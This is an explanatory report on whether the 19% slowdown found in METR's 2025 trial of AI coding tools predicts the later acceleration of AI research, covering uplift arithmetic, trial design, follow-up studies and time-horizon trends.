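# Do early productivity slowdowns from AI tools predict later acceleration of AI research?

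## The question and the terms needed to answer it

AI research automation is the use of AI systems for the work that improves AI systems: writing and debugging code, running experiments, and preparing training data. The companies that build the leading models already use those models this way. Forecasters try to estimate how much this speeds up AI progress, and two measurements by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit, seem to support opposite answers.

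*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial, run from February to June 2025, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools. The programmers had expected the tools to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed the tools had cut it by 20%.

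The other result appeared on November 5, 2026, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was improving its models' performance on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that AI itself was much of the reason. Outsiders can check only part of METR's case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

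Could a forecaster who saw the slowdown in 2025 have foreseen the acceleration? How much weight should a forecast of faster AI research give to an early mixed or negative result? The two findings appear to contradict each other partly because they concern different quantities. The trial timed single programming tasks, whereas the assessment concerned how fast a company's models improve, which depends on more than programming.

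### Why forecasters care about uplift

Uplift is the factor by which AI tools change how fast people work. A value of 1 means no change, 2 means twice the speed, and anything below 1 is a slowdown. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word suggests improvement.

AI research produces better AI systems, which researchers can use in the next round of work. If each system gives them a larger uplift than its predecessor did, each improvement arrives sooner than the last. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to the computer scientist I. J. Good, who wrote in 1964 that an "intelligence explosion" would follow the first machine smarter than a human. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) quotes a more exact notion, self-sustaining acceleration,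 in which AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress with no growth in human labor, computing power or any other outside input.

However, Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so uplift has to keep growing just to maintain a new, higher pace. Whether the loop accelerates or fades depends on whether uplift grows fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of new discoveries.

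In August 2025, soon after the trial ended, forecasters gave an 8 to 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Effective compute is a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of the software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study with the same two figures for the chance that six years of AI progress would happen in two. In that study, specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters, who are skilled generalists, gave 8%.

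Toner and colleagues report that a July 2025 workshop of researchers, policy experts and forecasters reached no consensus on whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or level off. They warned that new evidence might not settle the disagreement, because participants hold different assumptions about how AI research works. For example, one reader could take an uplift below 1 as evidence that the loop fails at its first link, while another could see it as a temporary result of a particular set of tools.

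### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Becker and colleagues measured **time per task**, comparing how long a programmer takes to do a task with AI to how long the same kind of work takes without it. For programming tasks, the ratio of the two times is the coding uplift.

Even this depends on which tasks are timed. METR (2026), in a note on how people shift between tasks, gives the example of a software engineer who splits an eight-hour day evenly between documents and pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). Each takes an hour, so the engineer finishes four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The old workload now takes six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 8/6, or 1.33. But if the engineer still spends four hours on each kind of task, the day now produces four documents and eight pull requests. That workload would have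 taken twelve hours without AI, an uplift of 12/8, or 1.5.

The gain in value lies between the speedups on the old and new tasks. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, a factor of 1.41. The gap between the two speedups widens as AI gets better at one kind of work. If a pull request had taken five hours before AI and one hour after, the speedup would be 1.67 on the old tasks and 3 on the new ones, and value would rise by a factor of 2.24. Much of the extra speed then goes into work that nobody would have done when it took longer.

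The ordering holds only for people who know how much AI helps them with each task and plan their day accordingly, and the programmers in the 2025 trial did not know. Still, the pattern appears in self-reports. In an early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. METR suspects even the lower figures may be too high. It also thinks the 2025 trial probably timed a mix somewhere between old tasks and new ones.

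**Finished output** is software that people release and use, or experiments that someone completes. Saving time on one step does not necessarily increase finished output, since a programmer who writes code in half the time may then wait just as long for a colleague to review it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* that large gains on individual tasks only partly carried through to software that was shipped and used. Pass-through is the share of gains on individual tasks that reaches finished output. Counting lines of code or pull requests can overstate output, because AI can make code wordier or split the same work into smaller pieces. Becker and colleagues designed their trial to avoid this problem.

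**Researcher uplift** covers everything a researcher does, including reading, thinking, choosing experiments and interpreting them. Cotra pictures an uplift of 10 as a time bubble in which a researcher lives through ten days for each day that passes outside. This is a much stronger claim than saying that each researcher has a team of ten, because ten people working together rarely get ten times as much done. It is also stronger than a coding uplift of 10, which would leave the rest of the job as slow as before.

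**AI research acceleration** is the factor by which AI speeds up overall progress in AI capabilities. It is usually smaller than researcher uplift, because progress also depends on having computing power to test ideas and train the final model, and faster researchers don't automatically get more of it.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated how far apart these numbers can be for one company at one time. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that coding had filled half of a researcher's time and that AI sped up nothing else, Kwa got a researcher uplift of about 2.8. Allowing for computing power reduced the speedup of overall research to about 1.77. Kwa's colleagues dispute some of the assumptions, and all the figures fall if AI-written code is much wordier than human code. Still, the calculation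 shows that a company can produce 8 times as much code while its research progresses less than twice as fast. By the same reasoning, if AI has doubled a company's overall rate of progress, its researchers must be working far more than twice as fast.

### Reading a change in time as a change in speed

Becker and colleagues report the percentage change in completion time. They divide the expected time with AI by the expected time without it and subtract 1; call the result S. A positive S means that tasks take longer. Uplift is a matter of speed, which is the inverse of time, so

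uplift = 1 / (1 + S).

The programmers in the trial took 19% longer to finish tasks with AI, so they worked at 1/1.19, or about 84%, of their speed without it. In an hour with AI, they did what would otherwise have taken them about 50 minutes. Their speed therefore fell by 16%, although news reports on the trial usually cite the 19% figure. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that "speedup" and "slowdown" properly refer to rates, while its percentages refer to time.

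The sign can also be confusing. METR (2026) reported a "speedup of -18%" for programmers from the original trial who returned for a follow-up experiment that began in August 2025. The minus sign means that they took 18% less time with AI, so they worked about 1.22 times as fast (1/0.82).

| Result | Change in time | Uplift | Range of uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast for the 2025 trial | 39% less | 1.64 | |
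| Programmers' own forecast | 24% less | 1.32 | |
| Measured in the 2025 trial | 19% more | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
| Measured in the follow-up, returning programmers | 18% less | 1.22 | 0.92 to 1.61 |

The ranges are METR's confidence intervals, converted in the same way. The follow-up's range includes 1, so its data are compatible with no gain. METR considers those data unreliable because many programmers were by then unwilling to do half of their work without AI.

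To compare two results, one divides the later uplift by the earlier one. Going from 0.84 to 1.22 is an increase by a factor of 1.45. Subtracting percentages of time works reasonably well for small changes but badly for large ones, because cutting the time a task takes by 50% doubles speed, cutting it by 75% quadruples speed, and cutting it by 90% multiplies speed by ten. A late saving of a few percentage points can therefore increase speed by a larger factor than a large early saving.

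This arithmetic cannot convert any of the four quantities into another. For example, an uplift of 0.84 on programming tasks does not mean that AI research slowed by 16%, and the doubling at Anthropic does not mean that its programmers finish a task in half the time.

### Three readings of an early slowdown

A forecaster in 2025 could have taken the 0.84 as evidence that AI would not accelerate AI research, but only by assuming that the result would carry over from the trial's programmers to AI researchers, and from the tools of early 2025 to later ones. There is a decent case for this reading, because AI research involves a lot of programming, and the trial found that some of the best tools available slowed skilled programmers down on projects they knew well. The trial also gave a reason to discount users' enthusiasm, since the programmers had felt faster while they were slower.

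A historian of technology might see the slowdown as an adoption dip, in which productivity falls after people take up a new technology and later recovers. The benefits are delayed because people need time to learn the tool and rearrange their work around it. Economists have a formal version of this, the productivity J-curve. If it applies, the slowdown is a mildly encouraging sign, because gains should follow. Kwa attributes part of what METR saw in 2025 to inexperience with AI, which fits this explanation. But productivity also falls at first when people adopt a tool that never becomes useful, so an early slowdown alone doesn't show that a recovery will follow.

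Alternatively, 0.84 may be a fair measurement but of little use for forecasting, because the tools were about to change. Becker and colleagues wrote that their results did not rule out a speedup in exactly the same setting from future models, or from better use of the models they had tested. On this view, a forecaster in 2025 would have done better to look at how fast the models were improving.

Evidence can help distinguish these readings because they lead to different expectations. If the slowdown was an adoption dip, programmers should get faster with the same tool as they gain practice and reorganize their work. If the tools were the problem, new models should help even people who have learned nothing in the meantime. If AI was never going to speed up research, practice and better models should either help little or speed up coding without speeding up AI progress. Mixtures are likely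 because programmers can learn while the tools improve, which makes those two causes hard to separate afterward.

The sections below test the readings in the order a forecaster would need to. They start with what the trial measured and how widely its result applies, then cover later measurements, the cause of the slowdown, and what followed similar slowdowns with earlier technologies. The remaining sections cover the path from faster coding to finished software and to the pace of AI progress, a check against the acceleration measured at Anthropic, and how to use an early measurement in a forecast.

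## What the 2025 trial measured and how far its result reaches

Before the trial, most experiments had found that AI tools made programmers faster. One that Becker and colleagues discuss found a 56% speedup in building a simple web server. But small, standard exercises like this suit AI unusually well, partly because models have probably seen many similar programs in training. Studies of real work had found gains of 14 to 51%, but they counted lines of code, saved changes or pull requests, which AI can inflate. Becker and colleagues instead timed real tasks that programmers had defined in advance.

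### How the trial worked

The 16 programmers were regular contributors to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had worked on their project for an average of five years. On average, the projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. They included scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, and the main compiler for the Haskell programming language. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour.

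Each programmer listed bugs to fix, features to add and other jobs they wanted to do anyway, splitting big ones into pieces of about two hours or less. For each task, they forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. An early batch of 25 tasks was randomized differently, but leaving it out barely changes the result. The programmers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden.

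When AI was allowed, programmers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can search and edit files and run commands. They mainly used it with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time. The programmers recorded their screens and reported how long they had worked on each task, including time spent on any changes a reviewer asked for.

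### How completion times became a 19% slowdown

A simple comparison of averages gives a slowdown of 34%. Part of that was bad luck, because the coin flips happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Programmers had forecast that those tasks would take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

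Here T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the programmer could use AI and 0 otherwise, F is the programmer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε covers everything else that made a task quick or slow. Including F adjusts for how big the task looked beforehand, so β measures the remaining difference between the two groups. Programmers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so the outcome could not have influenced the forecasts. The proportional change in time is e^β − 1, and the estimate of β was about 0.17, which gives the 19% increase.

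METR puts the 95% confidence interval for the change in completion time at +2% to +39%, which corresponds to a one-hour job taking 61 to 83 minutes with AI. On the logarithmic scale of the regression, the estimate is about 2.2 standard errors above zero. This is decent evidence of a slowdown in this group, but its size is very uncertain.

The interval also depends on who the conclusion is about. The standard calculation treats the tasks as the sample. A calculation that also accounts for the chance of recruiting different programmers gives a somewhat wider interval. Because the standard interval starts at +2%, it wouldn't have to widen much to include zero.

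The result holds up better against changes in how time is measured. On tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown is 25% when measured by recording length and 24% when measured by the programmers' own time reports. When the study ended, 27 tasks were still under review, so Becker and colleagues had to estimate how long the remaining work would take. Extreme assumptions favoring one group or the other still gave slowdowns of 14% and 23%.

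Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, objects to the error bars because the analysis assumes that the time one task takes doesn't depend on the other tasks. But programmers chose the order of their work, and they could get tired or learn something on one task that helped with the next. If they did the AI-forbidden tasks while fresh and left the AI-allowed ones for the evening, AI would look worse than it was. Becker and colleagues heard no reports of this, though they could not rule it out.

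Recht concludes that the design cannot give a precise estimate of AI's effect on speed. This is a good reason not to care whether the slowdown was 12% or 25%, but a weaker reason to doubt that there was one. Tiredness and learning would have to affect the two groups of tasks differently to make the trial appear to show a slowdown.

### The gap between felt and measured speed

Almost everyone had expected the opposite result, that AI would save time. The programmers forecast that it would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were even more optimistic, with 34 economists predicting a cut of 39% and 54 machine-learning experts a cut of 38%. The experts had read a description of the projects and the trial's design, and METR offered to pay them more for accurate predictions.

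METR (2025) thinks the finding that developers overestimated AI's effect on their speed is better established than the slowdown, and more likely to appear in other settings. It considered leading its presentation of the trial with "Developers Overestimate Speedup", but decided against this because it trusted its measurement of the slowdown and did not want to play down a result that conflicted with its own earlier work on AI capabilities.

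The gap between perceived and actual speed is a more reliable finding than the slowdown itself. The programmers thought tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI, but they actually took 1.19 times as long, so the programmers overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. Even if the true slowdown was only 2%, the bottom of the confidence interval, the factor would still be almost 1.3.

The programmers' forecasts of how long tasks would take did correlate with the actual times, at about 0.6. They also had some idea of which tasks suited AI better, although they greatly overestimated its overall benefit. The slowdown was smaller on tasks where they expected AI to save more time, and it disappeared where they expected to save at least a third of the time.

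Memory may account for some of the error, since each programmer gave a single estimate for all their AI tasks, some of them weeks after finishing the last one. Comfort may also have contributed. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% of the programmers kept using Cursor after the study. A tool that makes work more pleasant can be worth having even if it's slower, but how people feel about it will mislead a forecaster who wants to know about speed.

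Becker (2025), in *Long Tasks and Experienced Open Source Dev Productivity*, stresses the gap because one proposed way to estimate the acceleration of AI research is to ask researchers how much faster AI makes them. The trial gives strong reason not to take their answers at face value, but it does not supply a correction factor. Dividing every self-reported speedup by 1.5 would assume that people misjudge later tools by the same factor as the trial's 16 programmers misjudged the tools of early 2025.

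### Where the time went

Becker and colleagues had people label 143 hours of screen recordings, at a resolution of about ten seconds, and kept 84 hours that passed their checks. When AI was allowed, programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code, reading and searching for information. They spent more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output, and they were idle more often.

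Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of the time, and waiting for it took about 4%. If AI stretches a one-hour task to 71 minutes, these two activities take about 9 minutes, less than the 11 minutes added. AI also saved some time on coding, so prompting, idling and other activities must account for the rest. This breakdown is only rough, because the labelers started with shorter recordings. According to *Not So Fast* (Newman, 2025), it omits many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns.

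### Twenty-one possible causes

Becker and colleagues checked 21 possible explanations against the recordings, interviews, surveys and subgroups of the data.

| Evidence | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| Supports a contribution (5) | Overoptimism about AI; programmers' familiarity with their projects; large and complex projects; unreliable AI output; project knowledge that nobody had written down |
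| Unclear (10) | Overuse of AI because of the experiment; unusual tasks; tasks that grew when AI was available; the order of the tasks; who agreed to take part; trading speed for ease; weaker first versions of pull requests; below-average skill with AI tools; waiting for the AI; failing to get the best out of the models |
| Against (6) | An unfamiliar editor; cheating or too little use of AI; unfinished tasks; the way of measuring time; the statistical method; outdated models |

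Nobody in the trial had to use AI, so a programmer who cared only about speed and knew that AI was slowing them down could have stopped using it. A lasting slowdown from an optional tool therefore means that people overestimate how much it helps them, or accept the lost time for some other reason, such as comfort.

The programmers knew the projects well, which made it hard for AI to speed them up. It slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best and on tasks for which they needed little documentation. AI was more useful when the work was unfamiliar. One programmer who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points when someone saves or shares code) thought a task involving them would have taken three more hours without AI.

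The projects were difficult for the AI. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% of them said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded the result and did the work by hand. The models also lacked the programmers' undocumented knowledge, such as why an odd-looking line of code was needed for older data.

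One of the unclear causes is that programmers may have done more thorough work when they could use AI, in which case the slowdown would partly reflect extra work. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when AI was allowed, but line counts vary so much between tasks that the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.16). Programmers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks also had a smaller slowdown than the rest, whereas this explanation would predict a larger one.

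These explanations have much less support than the main result. The trial randomized whether a programmer could use AI on a task, but not how well the programmer knew the code or how large the project was. Becker and colleagues warn that they had too little data to test so many subgroups, and call the analysis speculative. Still, a forecaster who wants to know whether the slowdown will last has to start with practical causes like these.

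### Did the programmers lack practice?

The most common objection to the trial is that its programmers were new to the AI tools. Although 93% had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, 56% had never used Cursor. The programmer Simon Willison suggested that the trial mainly measured people who were still early in a steep learning curve, and *On METR's AI Coding RCT* calls inexperience by far the strongest counterargument.

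Becker and colleagues checked in three ways whether inexperience with Cursor explained the slowdown. Programmers who had used Cursor before the study slowed down about as much as those who had not. Leaving out each person's first eight AI tasks made little difference to the result. Programmers also showed no clear improvement over their first 50 hours of use.

Beyond 50 hours of Cursor use, the data seemed to show a speedup of roughly 25%, but those data came from one programmer. After publication, a second programmer revised their reported Cursor use before the study upward, to more than 100 hours. AI had slowed this person down, and moving their tasks into the most experienced group reduces that group's speedup to about zero. In Becker's talk, an audience member said that others might also have underestimated their hours, and Becker agreed that the question remains open.

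Nate Rush, who led the trial with Becker, replied to Willison for the team. He said some earlier studies had found speedups among people with no more experience with their tools than the programmers in this trial, so inexperience alone does not explain the different result. He added that long practice with AI might also make people worse at working without it. AI would then appear to give a larger speedup, even though the programmers were no faster with it than before.

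In the discussion of *On METR's AI Coding RCT*, an adviser on the trial's statistics added that by the end, 14 of the 16 programmers rated themselves as average or better users of Cursor. The adviser also pointed out that the expert forecasters predicted a large speedup even though they had been told that only 25% of the programmers had used Cursor before, so if inexperience caused the slowdown, the experts did not anticipate it. The true figure was 44%.

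All this makes it unlikely that a few more days with Cursor would have removed the slowdown. It provides very little evidence about people with hundreds of hours of practice, as Rush also acknowledged.

### Would other programmers have slowed down?

The trial had only sixteen participants. AI slowed down twelve of them and sped up four. The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025) reports that one of the four, Quentin Anthony, cut completion times by 38%, an uplift of about 1.6. Individual results like his are noisy, so they are weak evidence about how to use AI well. The number of tasks each participant completed ranged from two to 28. Self-selection may also have skewed the group, since heavy users of AI had reason to avoid a study that took it away for half of their tasks, and this problem became serious in METR's follow-up.

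The projects' high standards also limit how far the result applies. An AI-written change could work and still be unacceptable because it ignored the project's conventions or lacked tests. When METR gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to AI agents working alone, the agents often wrote working code that people could not easily use as it was. Where a rough solution is good enough, much of the checking and cleaning up is unnecessary. Becker and colleagues say their result is compatible with large speedups on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

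There was little evidence for that possibility at the time. Becker described an unpublished hackathon in which METR let a random half of the teams use AI. As Becker remembered it, the judges scored those teams about four percentile points higher, but the estimate was extremely noisy and had not been fully reviewed.

These programmers differ from the staff of AI companies in ways that matter for forecasting AI research. Newman points out that some work at those companies, such as writing code for a small training experiment, suits AI better than maintaining a huge old project. Their engineers may also be better at using their own tools, and they can share tips with colleagues. These differences suggest that uplift at AI companies was higher than 0.84, but they don't show how much higher.

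Becker gives a reason not to dismiss the trial on these grounds. The software that runs a company's models for its customers may resemble a mature open-source project more than a throwaway experiment. If AI speeds up experiments but not work on this software, that work can hold back overall progress. At least 40 of the trial's 246 tasks also had some connection to AI research, since they came from machine-learning libraries, including GPT-NeoX, which people use to train language models. Still, the trial measured only AI's effect on coding productivity.

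### A checklist for uplift studies

A forecaster can use the same five questions to decide how much weight to give the headline number of any uplift study, whether its result is encouraging or not.

| Question | The 2025 trial | What this means for a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part? | 16 experienced open-source programmers, with an average of five years on their projects; 44% had used Cursor before | Weak evidence about beginners, expert AI users and AI company staff |
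| Which tasks? | 246 real tasks, about two hours each, mostly in large, mature projects with high standards | Relevant to maintaining complex software; says little about new projects, quick experiments or research decisions |
| Which tools? | Mostly Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet; most tasks date from February and March 2025 | A measurement of one generation of tools, with no information about the trend |
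| What outcome? | Working time per task, including changes after review; 19% longer with AI | A coding uplift of 0.84, not a measure of researcher uplift or AI research acceleration |
| How wide is the interval? | +2% to +39% | Good evidence against a large average speedup in this setting; poor evidence about the exact size of the slowdown |

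## Comparing the slowdown with later measurements

The 2025 trial measured tools that soon went out of date. In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with newer tools, and published the results in February 2026. In the meantime, many programmers had started using coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can carry out many steps of a task on their own. The new results were better for AI, but METR trusts them less than the earlier results.

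### The follow-up trial

Ten of the original 16 programmers took part again, and METR recruited 47 others. Together they worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. Half of the programmers had at least ten years of experience. The newcomers' projects were more varied than those in the first trial, and some were smaller, newer and less mature. METR again decided at random, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI.

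The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). The uplift was therefore about 1.22 for the returning programmers and 1.04 for the new recruits.

METR writes these savings as speedups of "-18%" and "-4%", where the minus sign means that tasks took less time. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the newer models as causing "material acceleration", unlike those of early 2025.

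"Material acceleration" is a stronger claim than the numbers support by themselves, because both intervals include zero change. The new recruits' interval also makes a large average gain unlikely on the tasks they submitted. They gained less than the returning programmers, even though AI should help more on small, new projects, but the difference is only about one standard error and could easily be chance. METR's case for an acceleration depends partly on what programmers told it about the people and tasks missing from the data.

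### Missing programmers and missing tasks

A trial like this needs people who are willing to do half of their tasks without AI. By late 2025 METR had trouble finding them, and those who expected the most from AI had the strongest reason to decline. In surveys, 30 to 50% of the programmers who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand, so the data would not include the tenfold speedup on those tasks.

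To see how this hides a gain, suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to half an hour each. The table shows the result if the programmer submits all ten tasks, or withholds some of the four that AI speeds up.

| Tasks submitted | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Change in time | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
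| All ten | 20 | 14 | 30% less | 1.43 |
| Eight, without two that suit AI | 16 | 13 | 19% less | 1.23 |
| Six, without any that suit AI | 12 | 12 | None | 1.00 |

The survey figure is a share of programmers, not of tasks, so the real bias may be smaller than in the lower rows. If four in ten such programmers withhold two tasks each and the other six submit everything, the group's measured saving is 26%, slightly below the true 30%. METR also thinks the bias is limited, because the selection seems to affect only a minority of programmers and tasks. However, the missing people probably include the most active AI users, who may be the best guide to what happens at AI companies.

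Withheld tasks bias the estimate downward only if programmers can tell which tasks AI will speed up. Programmers in the 2025 trial could tell to some extent, so the tasks that programmers withheld from the follow-up probably had larger gains than the ones they submitted.

A refusal to take part is weaker evidence of a large speedup than a withheld task. One new recruit compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, which is a complaint about effort as much as time. Most programmers in the first trial kept using Cursor even though AI had slowed them down. The refusals probably lower the estimate too, though this is less certain than for the withheld tasks.

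METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Programmers then gave up less money if they refused to take part or withheld a task, so the cut probably made both problems worse and lowered the estimate further. METR believes that programmers' higher expectations of AI mattered more. Still, the two trials differed in pay as well as in tools.

Agents made it harder to measure the time spent on each task. Suppose a programmer runs two agents at once, on tasks that would each take an hour by hand, and both tasks are ready after an hour. The programmer has worked at twice the normal speed, but if they record an hour for each task, no gain appears in the data. A programmer who counts only the minutes spent actively on each task may make the opposite error, by leaving out time lost in switching between them. On balance, the design probably understates the benefit of running several agents,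 since programmers were supposed to work on one task at a time.

Some programmers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI on it, and one finished none of the tasks assigned without AI. If people gave up on the longest of these, the average time without AI would be too short, which would again hide a gain from AI. Other problems could bias the estimate in either direction. For example, some programmers said that their code quality, or how much testing and documentation they did, differed depending on whether they used AI, so the times with and without AI would be for different amounts of work.

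METR concludes that its estimate of an 18% saving is probably a lower bound on AI's true effect on these programmers. That conclusion accounts for bias but not for chance, and with only ten people, chance could produce an 18% estimate even if the true saving were smaller.

The bias should also grow as the tools improve, because more people will refuse to work without them. If METR kept repeating this trial, measured uplift could level off while true uplift was still rising. A forecaster who saw flat results could not conclude that progress had stalled without first checking how many people had refused to take part.

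### Comparing two models on one task

METR considered several new designs. One was to assign each programmer to work either always or never with AI. Programmers would then have no reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part, and the experiment would be less able to detect an effect. Another was to run shorter experiments with higher pay. A third, which METR tried next, was to give everyone the same task.

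METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a research note from November 30, describes a pilot in which everybody had AI. METR assigned participants at random to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. They had eight hours of active human time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is additional training that adapts an existing model to a particular use.)

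Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what participants with Opus 4.6 had achieved after eight hours, a speedup of about 1.8 times. This was a first test of the method on a single task, and METR reported it in a research note, which gets less review than its main research posts. The result is decent evidence that the newer model helped more, but a poor basis for estimating how much it speeds up work in general.

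The design avoids several of the follow-up's problems. METR chose the task, so participants couldn't withhold the work that suited AI best. Nobody had to work without AI, so enthusiastic users had less reason to refuse to take part. The time limit applied to active human time, so what people did while an agent was running mattered less. Random assignment makes the two groups similar in skill on average, so a difference in results should come from the models and how people used them.

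However, we can't tell from the pilot how much either model helps compared with no AI, because no group worked by hand. Fable 5's uplift on this task would be about 2.2 if Opus 4.6's was 1.2, but about 1.4 if Opus 4.6 slowed people down, with an uplift of 0.8.

The returning programmers' 1.22 from the follow-up can't be multiplied by 1.8, because those programmers used earlier tools and did different work on their own projects. Ratios can be multiplied only if the people and tasks are comparable and the second comparison starts from the tool that the first one measured.

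A ratio of times can also make a small difference in results look large. Suppose people with the older model cut the script's running time from 100 minutes to 50 in their first four hours, but only get it down to 48 in the next four. If people with the newer model reach 48 minutes in four hours, they count as twice as fast, although their script runs only two minutes faster than the other group's did after four hours. Optimization work often has diminishing returns like this. When the later hours are as productive as the early ones, a ratio of 1.8 means a much larger difference in results.

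The task also suited AI. Running time is easy to measure, so a model can try a change, time the script and keep the change if it helps. METR describes the pilot as a method for measuring researcher uplift, but this task covered only one piece of engineering and left out much of a researcher's job, such as deciding which experiments are worth running.

Evidence from everyday work is less encouraging. A US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 from June 12 until July 1, 2026, so its users in Claude Code had to switch to older models, mostly Opus 4.8. Yining Hua of Harvard treated this as a natural experiment. According to an AI-generated summary, Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), Hua found that the rate at which projects accepted these developers' changes hardly moved. Five model upgrades in 2026 brought no reliable increase either.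 Starting to use a coding agent made much more difference than the choice of model.

Hua's result is compatible with the pilot. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6, so the step down from Fable 5 was probably smaller than the gap METR tested. Two and a half weeks is also a short time, and the number of accepted changes depends on reviewers as well as on coding speed. But Hua's result is a good reason not to assume that a speedup of 1.8 on one timed task produces 1.8 times as much finished software.

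### An upper bound from coding transcripts

Heavy users of AI are the people most likely to be missing from the follow-up. To estimate how much such people might gain, METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its own technical staff had produced in January 2026. For each person and day, it calculated

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / time spent with AI.

METR measured the time spent with AI by adding up the ten-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message. It counted each period once, even if the person was using several sessions. It estimated the time without AI by having one language model summarize long transcripts and another, GPT-5, estimate how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed. METR instructed GPT-5 to count only successful work and to ignore time spent setting up agents.

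The seven people's factors ranged from about 1.5 to about 13. METR considers each a soft upper bound on that person's true uplift, partly because people use AI for work they would not otherwise have done. In an internal survey at Anthropic, staff estimated that such work made up 27% of what they did with Claude. In a sample of one METR employee's pull requests, it made up about 47% of the estimated time the pull requests would have taken without AI. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) explains that speedups on such tasks overstate the gain in value.

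GPT-5 also tended to overestimate how long tasks would take without AI. Its estimates were usually higher than the 34 human estimates METR compared them with, typically by no more than a factor of two or three. It was better at ranking tasks by length, with a correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. The estimates are accurate enough to distinguish a factor of 1 from a factor of 10, but not a factor of 2 from a factor of 3.

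METR also asked several staff how much faster they had worked with Claude Code on particular days, and all their answers were below the calculated figures. If these staff overestimated their speedup, as the programmers in the 2025 trial did, the calculated figures are even further above the true speedup.

The factor also applies only to work done with Claude Code. METR gives the example of a researcher who codes for four hours at 4 times the normal speed and spends another four hours in meetings. The coding would have taken 16 hours by hand, so the day contains 20 hours' worth of work and the overall uplift is 2.5. The uplift also depends on whether one counts the tasks done now or those done before AI. If the researcher also spent half of each day coding before AI, the old day's work would now take five hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.6.

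The research group Epoch AI made a similar estimate for engineers who work on Codex and also calls its result an upper bound, for the same reason.

A single average for "programmers with AI" hides large differences among the seven, even though they worked at the same organization and used the same tool in the same month. The person with the highest factor averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, compared with 1.05 to 1.52 for the others. METR suspects that running more agents in parallel can save a lot of time, but it can't show that this caused the difference, and the extra tasks may have been less valuable. The person with the lowest factor, 1.5, probably gained less than 50% from AI.

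### How quickly the tools changed

METR's time horizons give a separate measure of how much the tools themselves improved. METR has people and AI models attempt the same tasks, and rates each task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which it has a 50% success rate.

The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025, while the first trial was under way. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks by November 2026. It estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or increases tenfold each year.

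METR's older estimate was a doubling every seven months, or slightly more than tripling each year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January 2026 update, had already reported the tenfold pace. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) made up a sizable share of computing spending. The November estimate does not yet show that slowdown.

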